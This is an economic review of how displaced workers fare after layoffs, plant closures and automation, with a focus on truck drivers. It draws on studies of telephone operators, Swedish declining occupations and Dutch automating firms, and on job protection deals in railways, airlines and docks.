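Earnings after job loss varied widely among the 30 long-serving workers of a small heating and ventilation company that closed in 2000, though most were men with the same trade qualification. Their average loss reached 38 percent of former pay in the third year. About a third had sharp losses at once, while others soon earned as much as their comparison group or more.

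Education, age, sex, occupation, place and former employer together explained only 17 percent of the variation in losses. Some of the rest must be noise, because a person's pay varies for many reasons. Hanushek and colleagues point out that the gaps were much wider among displaced workers than among similar people who kept their jobs, so noise cannot explain all of it. However, they counted people who became self-employed or took government jobs as earning nothing, so a German driver who bought a truck after the closure would have been recorded among those with the largest losses, even if business was good.

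In *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (2025), Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues compare the quarter of displaced workers who lost the least earnings with the quarter who lost the most. Over five years, both groups changed firms, occupations and regions about equally often. Those who lost least mostly moved straight away and then stayed put, while those who lost most moved later and kept moving.

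Workers in the United States also lost less when they found new jobs quickly. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, studied workers aged 25 to 55 in five states who had at least three years' tenure and left shrinking firms. Six years later, those who left in the spring of 2005 were earning about $1,000 a quarter less than otherwise expected. Workers who had started a new job in the same quarter had no loss on average by then. Those who had started in the next quarter were losing over $1,000 a quarter, and those who had been out of work for four quarters or more, over $3,000.

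Time without work may itself lower later earnings, or people with good prospects may find jobs quickly and would have done well anyway. Fallick and colleagues favour the first explanation. The link between joblessness and earnings losses was similar in boom and recession years, among men aged 35 to 44 and among new mothers, and among people who left the same firm. Workers who had taken a long time to find a job before were hardly more likely to do so again. But some people who changed jobs within a quarter had probably accepted a better offer as their firm declined. The same link appears at healthy firms, where more people leave by choice, so it is weak evidence that joblessness alone causes the losses. Fallick and colleagues also left out firms that closed completely and anyone who was still jobless after two years.

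### Older workers

These payroll studies stop at age 50 or 55, because beyond that it is hard to tell job loss from retirement. Nearly a third of truck drivers are 55 or over, so the studies exclude many of the drivers who may have the most to lose.

*Job Loss and Employment Behavior of Older Workers* (Chan and Stevens, 2001) used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same older Americans every two years. Four years after people lost a job at 55, their employment rate was still 20 percentage points below that of similar people who had not lost one.

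In draft estimates for men, the gap arises both because many displaced men took a long time to find work and because many soon left or lost their new jobs. A man who lost a job at 55 had a 59 percent chance of returning to work within a year and 74 percent within two. At 60 the two-year chance was about two thirds, and at 62, when reduced Social Security pensions become available, it was less than a third. Of the men who started a new job at 55 after a layoff, 42 percent had left it or lost it within three years, compared with 21 percent of men who had not been laid off. Only 61 percent of the displaced men were working two years after the layoff, compared with 91 percent of the others, and the gap took at least seven years to shrink to ten percentage points.

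Further layoffs caused much of that second round of departures. Men who kept their new jobs for six years or more tended to retire later than others, perhaps because the layoff had cost them savings. Years later, many of those without work still called themselves unemployed rather than retired.

The displaced men were poorer before they lost their jobs, so part of the gap might come from earlier differences. But adjusting for health, wealth, pension rights and earlier layoffs barely changed the results, and men whose whole workplace had closed did no better than men laid off individually. The data are also old, covering layoffs between 1984 and 1996, and Americans now work later in life than they did then.

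Gosselin and Johnson (2018), in *How Secure Is Employment at Older Ages?*, followed people in the same survey to 2016 and found that about half of those who worked full-time all year at ages 51 to 54 later lost a job and, as a result, earned less for years or were unemployed for a long time. Sass and Webb (2010), in *Is the Reduction in Older Workers' Job Tenure a Cause for Concern?*, found that leaving the job held at 50 before turning 57 more than doubled the likelihood of part-time work at 60, even for those who left by choice.

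### Age, tenure and the years left to work

Older workers usually have longer tenure and fewer years left to work, so a simple comparison by age mixes the effects of all three. The newest survey of displaced workers, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), can be used to separate age from tenure for one outcome, whether people were working in January 2026. The report gives figures for all displaced workers and for those with at least three years' tenure, and subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for those with less.

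| Age | Working, 3 or more years' tenure | Working, under 3 years' tenure | Not looking for work, 3 or more years' tenure | Not looking for work, under 3 years' tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 73% | 70% | 9% | 10% |
| 55 to 64 | 57% | 67% | 21% | 10% |

Among people who had held the lost job for less than three years, those aged 55 to 64 were almost as likely to be working as younger people, but among long-serving workers the gap was 16 percentage points. Most of that gap came from older people who had stopped looking for work. They may have retired on a pension from the old employer, or given up because no available job paid close to their old wage. The older groups probably contain only a few hundred people each, so their figures vary a lot from one report to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) found that 46.0 percent of long-serving men aged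 55 to 64 were working, compared with 57.0 percent two years later. Among long-serving workers aged 65 and over, the rate was 38.6 percent in 2026.

For those who found work, the survey reports pay by industry but not by age. Of the long-serving workers who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. Another 27 percent earned at least a fifth less. These figures understate the earnings loss, because they leave out any raises the old job would have brought.

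Age seems to affect mainly whether someone works again. Among people who do, the yearly loss depends more on how far the old job's pay exceeded the market rate, a gap that tends to grow with tenure, than on age. This fits the Pennsylvania results, where all the workers had long tenure and age made little difference. In the German study, people over 45 lost 1.5 years' pay and those under 30 lost 1.1, but the older group had probably also been with their firms longer. The same yearly pay cut costs a younger worker more in total because it can last for more working years.

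### Two drivers from one closed carrier

In an example that combines these effects, two drivers aged 57 and 32 lose their jobs when a unionised less-than-truckload carrier closes. Both would otherwise have worked to 65. Their pay cut is the Pennsylvania figure, which is close to the 26 percent that a union driver would lose if the whole union premium were rent. The older driver's chance of never working again is based on Chan and Stevens's estimates for men who had not returned to work within two years.

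| Assumed | Driver aged 57 | Driver aged 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before the closure | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Years with the carrier | 25 | 6 |
| Chance of never working again | 30% | 0% |
| Time out of work, if they find a job | 6 months | 3 months |
| Pay cut in the new job | 25% | 25% |

The results depend on how long the pay cut lasts. The payroll studies above follow people for only five or six years, but Lachowska and colleagues describe the losses found in earlier research as lasting and sometimes permanent. The results below therefore cover both a permanent cut and a milder case in which the cut shrinks evenly to zero over 20 years. They exclude inflation, unemployment benefits and general wage growth.

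| Lost pay up to age 65 | Driver aged 57 | Driver aged 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a job, cut is permanent | $214,000 | $759,000 |
| Finds a job, cut fades over 20 years | $182,000 | $248,000 |
| Never works again | $720,000 | – |
| Average, allowing for the chance of no job | $343,000 to $366,000 | $248,000 to $759,000 |
| Average as a share of remaining pay | 48% to 51% | 8% to 26% |

The 57-year-old driver's expected loss is about half of all remaining pay, and well over half of that loss comes from the 30 percent chance of never working again. How long the pay cut lasts has little effect on the older driver's loss, but it is the main factor for the 32-year-old. If the cut is permanent, the younger driver loses twice as many dollars as the older one, but has 33 years to retrain, change carriers or move.

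The figure for the older driver is probably too high, because some 57-year-olds would have retired before 65. A driver who had planned to retire at 62 would lose $450,000 by never working again, not $720,000.

The older driver also loses pension income. Suppose the union plan pays $100 a month from age 65 for each year of service. At the closure, the 57-year-old has earned a pension of $2,500 a month, and eight more years would have raised it to $3,300. The $800 difference adds up to $192,000 over a 20-year retirement. Some former Yellow employees expected to lose about $1,000 a month, though their plans were also underfunded. If the driver finds no work and draws the pension at once, it pays $1,300 a month for life, assuming the plan takes off 6 percent for each year before 65.

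The 32-year-old has earned a pension of only $600 a month and gives up the chance of another $3,300, but has decades to build one elsewhere. Both workers would lose less if their next carrier paid into a retirement plan, but Trick and Peoples found that non-union carriers are much less likely to offer one.

### What applies to truck drivers

Truck drivers hold a licence that any carrier will accept, while most people in these studies had no equivalent. If time out of work causes lasting losses, a driver who is back on the road within weeks should lose less than average. Drivers' skills are also less tied to one employer, so the match effect, the largest part of the loss in Washington, may be smaller. But heavy-truck drivers have to pass a regular medical examination, and an older driver who fails it cannot take the most obvious new job, driving for another carrier. In Chan and Stevens's draft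 estimates, men in very poor health returned to work at about half the monthly rate of men in excellent health.

The licence helps only if carriers are hiring. FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* gives revised government figures that are much worse than the first estimates. Trucking industry jobs fell about 8 percent, from 1,587,800 in January 2023 to 1,462,600 in January 2026. In May 2026 the total was above its level a year earlier for the first time since April 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023*. A driver laid off in the summer of 2026 therefore had better odds of finding another trucking job than one laid off in 2023.

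The displaced worker survey covers the bad years, but it has no separate figure for truck drivers, only for a group that also includes warehouse workers and other drivers. Of the long-serving workers displaced from this group, 65.4 percent had jobs in January 2026, about the same as the 66.1 percent for all occupations. Among workers of any tenure, it was 58.3 percent, well below the 67.6 percent for all displaced workers. These figures suggest that displaced workers in this group do not all find new jobs easily. But two years earlier, the rate for the long-serving workers was 78.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). The sample probably contains fewer than a hundred such workers, so part of the difference may be chance.

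Among people displaced from full-time jobs in transport and utilities who found new ones, about 69 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with 49 percent across all industries. This comparison rests on few people, and it leaves out those who became self-employed, about one in nine of the re-employed in this group. Payroll studies tend to miss them altogether.

Union drivers are the exception to the hopeful view of portable skills. In Washington, the employer premium explained only about 2 points of a 16 percent loss, because most displaced workers found employers that paid as well. Most of Yellow's 22,000 Teamsters could not move to another large union carrier, because few were left. At 1991 rates, moving from a national union less-than-truckload carrier to a non-union truckload carrier cut pay per mile by 43 percent, not counting time out of work. The employer premium was a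 small part of the loss in the payroll studies, but for these drivers it could easily be the largest.

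## Studies of occupations that technology shrank

If machines did all the driving, no carrier would need a displaced driver's licence, and decades of experience might be worth little in other occupations. Losing a job to technology could therefore harm a worker more than losing one to a closure or a recession. But an occupation can shrink for thirty years with few layoffs, because people retire and employers hire fewer replacements.

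### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and nearly all of them were young, white and American-born. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed mechanical exchanges in over half of its network, which let callers dial numbers themselves. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the company usually moved every customer to dial service at once.

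Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. Of the 2,845 cities of this size in their sample, 261 had switched by 1940. Larger cities generally switched first, but some of the timing was nearly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched.

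Researchers usually lose track of women between censuses because their surnames change when they marry. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by using FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users attach census records to their relatives' family trees. They matched each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. They then measured how much worse operators did than these neighbours ten years later, and compared that gap between cities that had switched and cities that had not.

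| Effect of the switch ten years later, in percentage points | Aged 16 to 20 at the start | Aged 21 to 25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5 | −7 | −14 |
| Working at all | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if working | +7 | +13 | +9 |

Among women aged 26 and over, the oldest group, about half of those who lost operator jobs to dial telephones were not working ten years later. Among younger women, the fall in employment was smaller and harder to distinguish from chance, so the figures do not show how many of those displaced found other work. Those who were working had more often moved to lower-paying occupations. The larger fall among the oldest group fits the surveys of displaced workers, in which age mainly affects whether someone works again. But that group included women as young as 26, in a period when many women stopped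 work on marrying, so the figures are a poor guide to the prospects of a 57-year-old driver.

Feigenbaum and Gross had no earlier pay data, so they assigned each occupation the median pay of the women in it in 1940. Operators who were still working in cities without the dial were in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than their neighbours' occupations. In cities that switched to the dial, most of that advantage disappeared. Operators' experience was apparently valuable only where employers still needed operators, and AT&T was nearly the only employer that did. Few displaced operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in offices and hotels.

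In a survey from the time, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor traced 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after the switch. The telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and other industries had hired 33, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

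Girls who reached working age after the switch did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women with jobs in these cities. Among young working women, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the extra typists and secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new work for women who could no longer become operators.

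The finding for this later generation is imprecise. The switch removed operator jobs for about 0.7 percent of all young women, whether working or not, and the margin of error on their employment rate was about 0.8 points either way. The data therefore cannot quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work. The new jobs paid about 1 percent less on average and about 2 percent less for those aged 16 to 20. In the cities the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch.

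### Declining occupations in Sweden

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied gradual declines in occupations, using registers that cover the whole Swedish population. They followed about 877,000 people from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013, and compared those whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not.

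In their study of Swedish workers, Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if employment in its American equivalent fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016. They used American occupational handbooks because these kept separate figures for small, shrinking occupations such as typists, which later Swedish statistics merged into larger groups. The handbooks also contained forecasts from the mid-1980s, so the researchers could compare occupations that had the same outlook then and concentrate on declines that workers had not expected. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, machine fitters and clothing seamstresses.

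By 2013, employment in these occupations was roughly 18 to 33 percent lower than it would have been if they had kept pace with others. People who had worked in them earned 2 to 5 percent less over the 28 years. The 5 percent figure comes from comparing people of the same sex, age, schooling, county and 1985 pay, and the 2 percent figure from also limiting the comparison to similar occupations and industries. The declines were milder in the second comparison, but in both, a 10 percent fall in an occupation's employment went with a fall of about 1 percent in career earnings.

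The workers lost little partly because they changed occupations. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and people in declining occupations were about 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar people in other occupations. Losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, when other jobs were scarce.

Edin and colleagues also compared the declines that the handbooks linked to a particular technology with all the others. They found no sign that the technology-linked declines cost workers more. This is the most direct evidence on whether technology does more damage than other causes of decline, though all of the declines in Sweden were fairly gradual.

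### The lowest-paid workers in an occupation

In Sweden, losses varied widely within occupations. When an occupation declined, workers who had been in the bottom third of its pay range in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work.

Standard economic theory predicts the opposite. Suppose everyone can move freely between typing and cashiering and chooses whichever pays them more. When demand for typists falls, the worst typists lose little, because they were earning little more than they could as cashiers. The best typists lose the most, because few of them would rank as high among cashiers and none could rank higher.

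To match their results, Edin and colleagues added two assumptions to this model. Some workers lose their jobs whether or not they want to leave, and workers take longer to find a new job if they would be less good at it. A weak typist who is laid off then loses months of pay as well as the old wage, while a strong one often finds a good new job before the old one ends. The model also fits the finding that the lowest-paid third spent about 63 more days unemployed than they otherwise would have, a fifth more than usual.

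Truck drivers might not follow this pattern, because the best-paid drivers had the largest union premiums to lose after 1980. Edin and colleagues warn that workers could lose more from future declines in occupations where people earn rents or have invested heavily in specialised skills.

Age made less difference than pay rank in the Swedish data. People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost between 1.5 and 6 percent of their earnings, much like the younger group. About half of their lost working time came from retiring slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because most had retired before their occupations shrank much.

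Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have limited the losses. Edin and colleagues' earlier estimates for the United States were similarly small, but noisier. Because the losses are measured against a comparison group, they are overstated if workers in growing occupations gained from new technology, and understated if people leaving declining occupations crowded into similar ones and held down pay there. Leaving out the groups of occupations where this crowding was most likely raised the estimated loss to between 3 and 6 percent.

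### Dutch firms that automate

Neither study shows what happens inside a firm that automates. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses a Dutch survey of how much businesses pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, including 3,125 in transport and storage.

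In most firms, spending on automation changed little from year to year, but 29 percent of firms had at least one year in which automation's share of costs was at least three times its average in the other years. Bessen and colleagues treated the largest such jump as the firm's automation event. They followed employees who had been with the firm for at least three years and compared them with similar employees at firms that automated five or more years later. Comparing only firms that automated avoids a misleading contrast with firms that never did, which tend to grow more slowly.

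The employees' wage income fell further behind each year. The gap was 1 percent of their former annual pay in the year of the event and 3 percent four years later. Over five years, the loss totaled 10 percent of a year's pay, or about €4,000, and unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of that loss. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of the remaining employees left the firm, against 8.8 percent at the comparison firms.

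Bessen and colleagues found no clear fall in daily pay among people who were working, and concluded that the loss came mainly from time without a job. But the extra time without a job does not seem to fully explain the loss. The average employee spent about 13 more days out of work over the five years, which is less than 4 percent of a year, or 5 percent of a year's working days. Daily pay may also have fallen by an amount too small for the study to detect.

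The published version, also called *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), finds a loss of 9 percent, with larger losses for older workers, people with a middle level of education, and employees of small firms. The 2020 draft reports that employees also became more likely to retire early. Neither version finds such losses from firms' spending on computers, so the effect on workers depended on the kind of technology their employers bought.

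The average loss of 9 or 10 percent of a year's pay is small compared with the losses after mass layoffs, but it covers everyone with three years' tenure, including the many who kept their jobs. If automation caused 10 in every 100 of these employees to leave, and they bore the entire loss, each would have lost about a year's pay over five years. That is not far below the 1.26 years' pay that Hanushek and colleagues found after closures in West Germany. The average worker loses much less from automation than from a closure, perhaps mainly because automation displaces fewer people. *Automatic Reaction* (2023), another version of the study, says that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

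The Dutch data do not include occupations, so the study cannot show whether the workers who left had been doing the work that their firms automated. Some may have found the same kind of work at a firm that had not yet automated, which would help explain why their daily pay held up.

### New requirements in the old occupation

New technology can also hurt workers who lose their jobs when an employer fails, because other firms may now want skills the old job never required. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured this effect in the United States, using the skills listed in online job adverts to estimate how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. In their account, displaced workers who lack the new skills move to lower-paying occupations that still use their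 old skills.

This suggests that workers lose more pay after a layoff, whatever its cause, when their occupation's requirements have changed. If the estimate applied to the 16 percent loss that Lachowska and colleagues measured in Washington State, technology would account for about 7 percentage points of it. Those points would probably overlap with the match effect, because an employer may keep paying for old skills that new employers no longer want. The estimate relies on comparing occupations, though, and those whose requirements changed most may have differed in other ways that also lowered pay.

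Truck driving has so far been a milder case because drivers' skills carry over from one carrier to the next. That would change if carriers moved long-distance freight to driverless trucks and hired people mainly to supervise them or to drive locally.

### Slow and abrupt replacement

| Study | Who | Speed of change | Average loss | Older workers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum and Gross | Telephone operators in smaller American cities, 1920 to 1940 | Overnight in each city | 4 points less likely to be working ten years later; occupations paid 5 to 6 percent less | 7 points less likely to be working (aged 26 and over) |
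| Edin and colleagues | Swedes in occupations that shrank after 1985 | About 30 years | 2 to 5 percent of earnings over 28 years | 1.5 to 6 percent at ages 37 to 48; smaller at 49 to 60 |
| Bessen and colleagues | Long-serving staff of Dutch firms that automated | Departures build up over five years | 9 to 10 percent of one year's pay, over five years | Larger than average, with more early retirement |

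The three losses are measured in different units. The Swedish loss looks smallest, but it builds up over most of a career and totals between 1 and 2.2 years of the workers' starting pay.

The speed of a decline matters because people leave occupations all the time. In Sweden, 29 percent of workers were still in the same occupation after 28 years, so about 4 percent left in an average year. Employment in the declining occupations fell behind employment in the others by at most 1.4 percent a year. Employers could in principle have managed the whole decline by replacing two of every three people who left, although some who left were no doubt forced out.

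Telephone operators left the occupation much faster, but not fast enough for attrition alone to absorb the job losses. In cities without dial service, about a quarter of operators were still operators ten years later, which implies that about 13 percent left each year. At that rate, an exchange that simply stopped hiring would have needed five years to lose half of its operators and almost twelve to lose 80 percent. The dial eliminated 80 percent of young operators' jobs at once, so women who would have stayed lost theirs.

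The number of operators in the telephone industry fell 16 percent between 1930 and 1940, from 182,000 to 153,000. Over the same decade, the share of operators who were young, white, American-born women dropped from 59 to 28 percent. Nationally, this was a modest decline in an ageing workforce, much as with the horse teamsters, but individual cities lost most of their operators overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate completely, because so much of the rest of its business depended on how operators worked. A technology can therefore spread slowly across a country and still affect the workers at each workplace suddenly.

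The same arithmetic applies to heavy truck drivers, about a tenth of whom leave the occupation each year. If the number of driving jobs halved over twenty years, it would fall by 3.4 percent a year, and carriers could manage that by hiring fewer new drivers. If it halved over five years, it would fall by about 13 percent a year, faster than drivers leave. Even if the national decline were slow, particular terminals or routes could close all at once.

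The studies found different kinds of losses. Dutch workers worked less, but their daily pay fell little or not at all, while telephone operators who kept working moved to lower-paying occupations. The difference may come from the number of other employers. A Dutch warehouse worker could move to a warehouse that had not automated, but a city that switched to dial had no other telephone company to hire operators.

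The studies also differ on age. Older workers lost more in the Dutch firms and the telephone exchanges, but the oldest Swedish workers lost least. The decline in Sweden was slow enough for them to retire first, while a switch to dial or a new warehouse system came too quickly for older staff to do the same. A 60-year-old driver is therefore fairly safe from a technology that takes fifteen years to spread, but could lose all the remaining years of pay if the technology reaches the driver's terminal next year.

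## Job protection agreements in railways, airlines, docks and trucking

American transport workers facing mergers, deregulation or new machinery have several times won promises of pay or work if their jobs disappeared. Railway workers and dockers received much of what they were promised, but airline workers received almost nothing. Congress promised truck drivers only that it would look at the problem later.

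### Payments out of railway merger savings

In 1933 Congress wanted the railways to merge duplicate facilities, but the Depression had already put hundreds of thousands of railway workers out of work. Congress therefore barred any railway that pooled facilities under the new law from cutting its workforce below the level of May 1933. *The Airline Labor Protective Provisions* (Northrup 1987), a study critical of job protection, cites this rule as a major reason that few railways merged anything.

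President Roosevelt pressed the railways and unions to agree on a replacement, and a senator had a bill ready that would have imposed one. In May 1936, 21 unions signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement with railways that made up 85 percent of the industry. The railways could now cut jobs when they merged operations, but they had to give 90 days' notice, negotiate the changes with the unions and compensate the workers.

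*The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections* (Griffin, 2017) sets out the terms from a union lawyer's point of view. A worker who moved to a lower-paid job got the difference in pay for up to five years. A worker who lost their job got 60 percent of former pay for up to five years, or could resign and take a lump sum of up to a year's pay. The railway also covered moving costs and losses on the sale of a house. Time's *Dismissal Pay* gives the example of a clerk with five years' service who could take either a year's pay at once or 60 percent of monthly pay for three years. The monthly payments came to 21.6 months' pay, and the clerk could keep them after finding another job.

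The agreement covered only job losses caused by two or more railways combining their operations. Workers laid off because their railway had lost freight to trucks got nothing from it.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which had to approve mergers, began to impose similar terms itself. In one case, a bankrupt railway's lease to a sister company would save $100,000 a year, partly by laying off 49 people and moving 20 more. The Commission estimated that protecting these workers would cost $290,000 over five years, against savings of at least $500,000. The workers would therefore get 58 percent of the savings for five years, and the company would keep all the savings after that. The Supreme Court upheld these terms in 1939, noting that about three quarters of the savings from railway mergers came from labour.

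Companies could afford protection because they paid for it out of the savings from job cuts. Where there were no savings to share, the Commission usually required no protection. For decades it refused allowances when a failing railway abandoned its lines, so workers at the weakest companies had the least protection.

In 1979 the Commission raised the standard in a case about two small dockside railways in Brooklyn. Under the *New York Dock conditions*, which still apply to large railway mergers, displaced workers can get their full former earnings for up to six years, depending on their length of service. The worker has to identify the merger and describe its effects, and the railway must then prove that something else caused the loss. Unlike the 1936 agreement, these rules reduce the payments by whatever the worker earns in a new job, so until the payments run out, someone who takes work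 at 70 percent of the old pay ends up with no more money than someone who stays at home.

Protection did not stop the railways from cutting jobs after deregulation in 1980, and researchers disagree about the pay of those who remained. *The Impacts of Deregulation on Railroad Labor* (Bitzan 1997) found that operating staff's real earnings rose, but another study it reviews found that train drivers' and conductors' real earnings fell by about 11 percent. Neither result shows how displaced workers fared. Large railways could also avoid the rules by selling track to new small railways, which could run it with non-union staff, because by the mid-1980s the Commission was no longer imposing protection on such sales.

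### Conrail and the Treasury

In 1976 the federal government combined the bankrupt railways of the Northeast into a new company, Conrail. There were no profits to compensate workers with, so Congress set up a $250 million fund. Anyone who had worked for five years when the law took effect was protected until age 65. A 30-year-old was therefore protected for 35 years, compared with six under similar federal schemes.

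Congress had been told that most of the money would go on one-off payments to people who left. Most of it went on monthly allowances instead, according to GAO's *Proposed Amendments to Title V of the Regional Rail Reorganization Act* (1980). GAO's *Employee Protection Provisions of the Rail Act Need Change* (1979) reported that estimates of the eventual cost ranged from $884 million to $1.7 billion and that none of them were reliable. The fund was empty by February 1980.

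GAO's *Unemployment Insurance and Special Employee Protection Programs* (1980) covers the Conrail scheme and one for redwood timber workers. Some recipients told the auditors that they had little financial need to work because the schemes replaced more than 75 percent of their income. These interviews do not show how many recipients would otherwise have found jobs, but they are consistent with the schemes' incentives. Conrail's protection also lasted far longer than anyone would need to look for work.

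Conrail also used the fund to pay train crew members who gave up their jobs under a deal to run trains with smaller crews. GAO thought this was legal but not what Congress had intended. The federal money helped Conrail get its union to agree to a labour-saving change. The U.S. Congress (1981) found that the payments had far exceeded expectations and had become an obstacle to better rail service and continued employment in the region, and it called for a different system.

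### Airlines: a right that arrived too late

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 promised two protections to people who had worked for a regulated airline for at least four years, as described in the federal court ruling *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (Gesell, 1986). The Treasury would make monthly payments to workers who lost jobs or pay when an airline went bankrupt or cut its full-time staff by at least 7.5 percent within a year. Protected workers laid off within ten years would also have the first right to be hired, in their own occupation, by any other airline that had been regulated before the Act.

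Workers could get the cash payments only if the Civil Aeronautics Board, the industry's regulator, found that deregulation was the major cause of the cuts. United's president had told Congress that nobody could separate the victims of deregulation from the victims of ordinary business conditions. Truckers and auditors had the same argument in 1982. The test never mattered for airline workers because Congress did not appropriate any money for the payments.

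Workers could claim the hiring right without proving what had caused their job loss, but the Department of Labor took until 1983 to issue final rules. A court then struck down the rules because the law unconstitutionally let Congress veto them. An appeals court revived the programme, and the department reissued the rules in December 1985. In *Implementation*, Steiner (1981), an analyst who had worked on the programme, blames the early delays on a lack of money, the president's public opposition to some provisions, and competition between agencies.

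The rules took effect in 1986, after airline employment had recovered from its fall between 1980 and 1983. Northrup argues that growth in airline jobs had made the hiring right unnecessary. That may be true of 1986, but workers laid off in the early 1980s needed the right when few airlines were hiring, and many airlines refused to recognise it until there were rules. Eight former employees of the collapsed Frontier Airlines were still suing United over the hiring right in the 1990s. Congress repealed the programme in 1998, according to the Department of Labor's *Airline Employee Protection Program* (2006).

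### Dockers and the container

Dockers had more control over their work than airline staff. On the West Coast, their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), enforced rules on how much cargo a sling could carry and how many men a gang needed. In October 1960 it gave up many of these rules under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which let employers change working methods and bring in labour-saving machinery.

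In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund. It guaranteed registered dockers 35 hours' pay a week if machinery reduced their work, and gave a lump sum of $7,920 to men who retired at 65 with 25 years' service. Less senior men without full registration did not share in the fund.

The pay guarantee was never really tested. War cargo for Vietnam kept the ports busy, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history. The union used it to pay 10,000 men bonuses of $1,200 each. The next contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the 35-hour guarantee, just as ports were investing in container cranes. In 1971, 15,000 dockers went on strike, partly to get a guarantee back, and won one.

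Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union, wrote in 1979 that membership had declined but nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen, in a passage quoted by Air Freight News. Fairley was not a neutral judge, but the dockers who kept their registration did do well. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). That figure covers only people paid for at least 2,000 hours, and it does not show what happened to men who would have become dockers if the old methods had survived.

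In New York, the International Longshoremen's Association accepted smaller gangs in the mid-1960s in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. Registered dockers got at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, later raised to 2,080 (40 hours a week), whether or not there was work. An older docker could draw the guarantee until he retired and had little reason to look for another job. This spared him the search for new work, which many displaced workers in their late fifties never find, but the scheme also paid men who might have worked elsewhere. Employers financed it largely through charges on cargo. As containers reduced the hours worked, more of the payroll went on idle time, and the charges gave shippers a reason to choose other ports.

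Containers still led to large layoffs on the docks, and major ports that resisted them lost their trade to neighbouring cities, according to *Historical perspectives on managing automation and other disruptions in transportation* (Brown, Safford and Sperling, 2019). Dockers continue to bargain over machinery. The East Coast union's 2025 contract bars fully automated terminals, while West Coast employers have said that their recent contracts allow automation.

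### What Congress left out for truckers

The 1980 Motor Carrier Act gave truckers none of these protections. Hendricks and Sassalos say the Act partly protected them against job loss, but the House report, quoted by GAO, contradicts this and promises only to look at the issue again if hardship followed. Congress had not forgotten the subject, since later that year it rewrote the rules on Conrail's allowances in its railway deregulation law.

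Congress never gave the Teamsters the rehiring priority they asked for in 1981. In 1982, GAO attributed trucking job losses to the recession, which weakened the case for a new law. Hendricks and Sassalos say displaced workers went largely uncompensated.

A hiring right like the one for airline workers would not have helped truck drivers much. The airline right applied only to companies that had been regulated before the change in the law. In trucking, those companies were losing freight, and most of the new jobs were at non-union firms that had just entered the industry. The number of regulated carriers rose by 4,225 in 1981 alone, and 3,953 of the additional carriers had revenues under $1 million. Even if the right had covered the new firms, a union driver would have got a job at a lower wage than before.

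Railway terms would have been worth much more. In 1981, Teamsters under the national freight contract earned $4.14 an hour more than non-union drivers in private fleets, or $8,280 over a 2,000-hour year. A driver who moved from the first kind of job to the second and qualified for six years of protection under the New York Dock conditions would have received nearly $50,000 in total.

But it is hard to see who would have paid. A railway merger saves money for a company that survives and can share the savings, whereas trucking deregulation mainly saved money for shippers. Many of the companies that had employed the displaced drivers were struggling or bankrupt. Congress would have had to tax freight or use general revenue, and such a promise can easily go unfunded, as the airline programme's did.

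### Pensions and the 2021 rescue

Some older truckers eventually got federal help through their pensions. Union carriers paid into multi-employer funds, which let a driver move between participating companies without losing credit for earlier service. But when a carrier closed, the remaining ones had to support its retirees. A 1980 law made departing employers pay a share of any shortfall, but a bankrupt carrier often could not pay in full.

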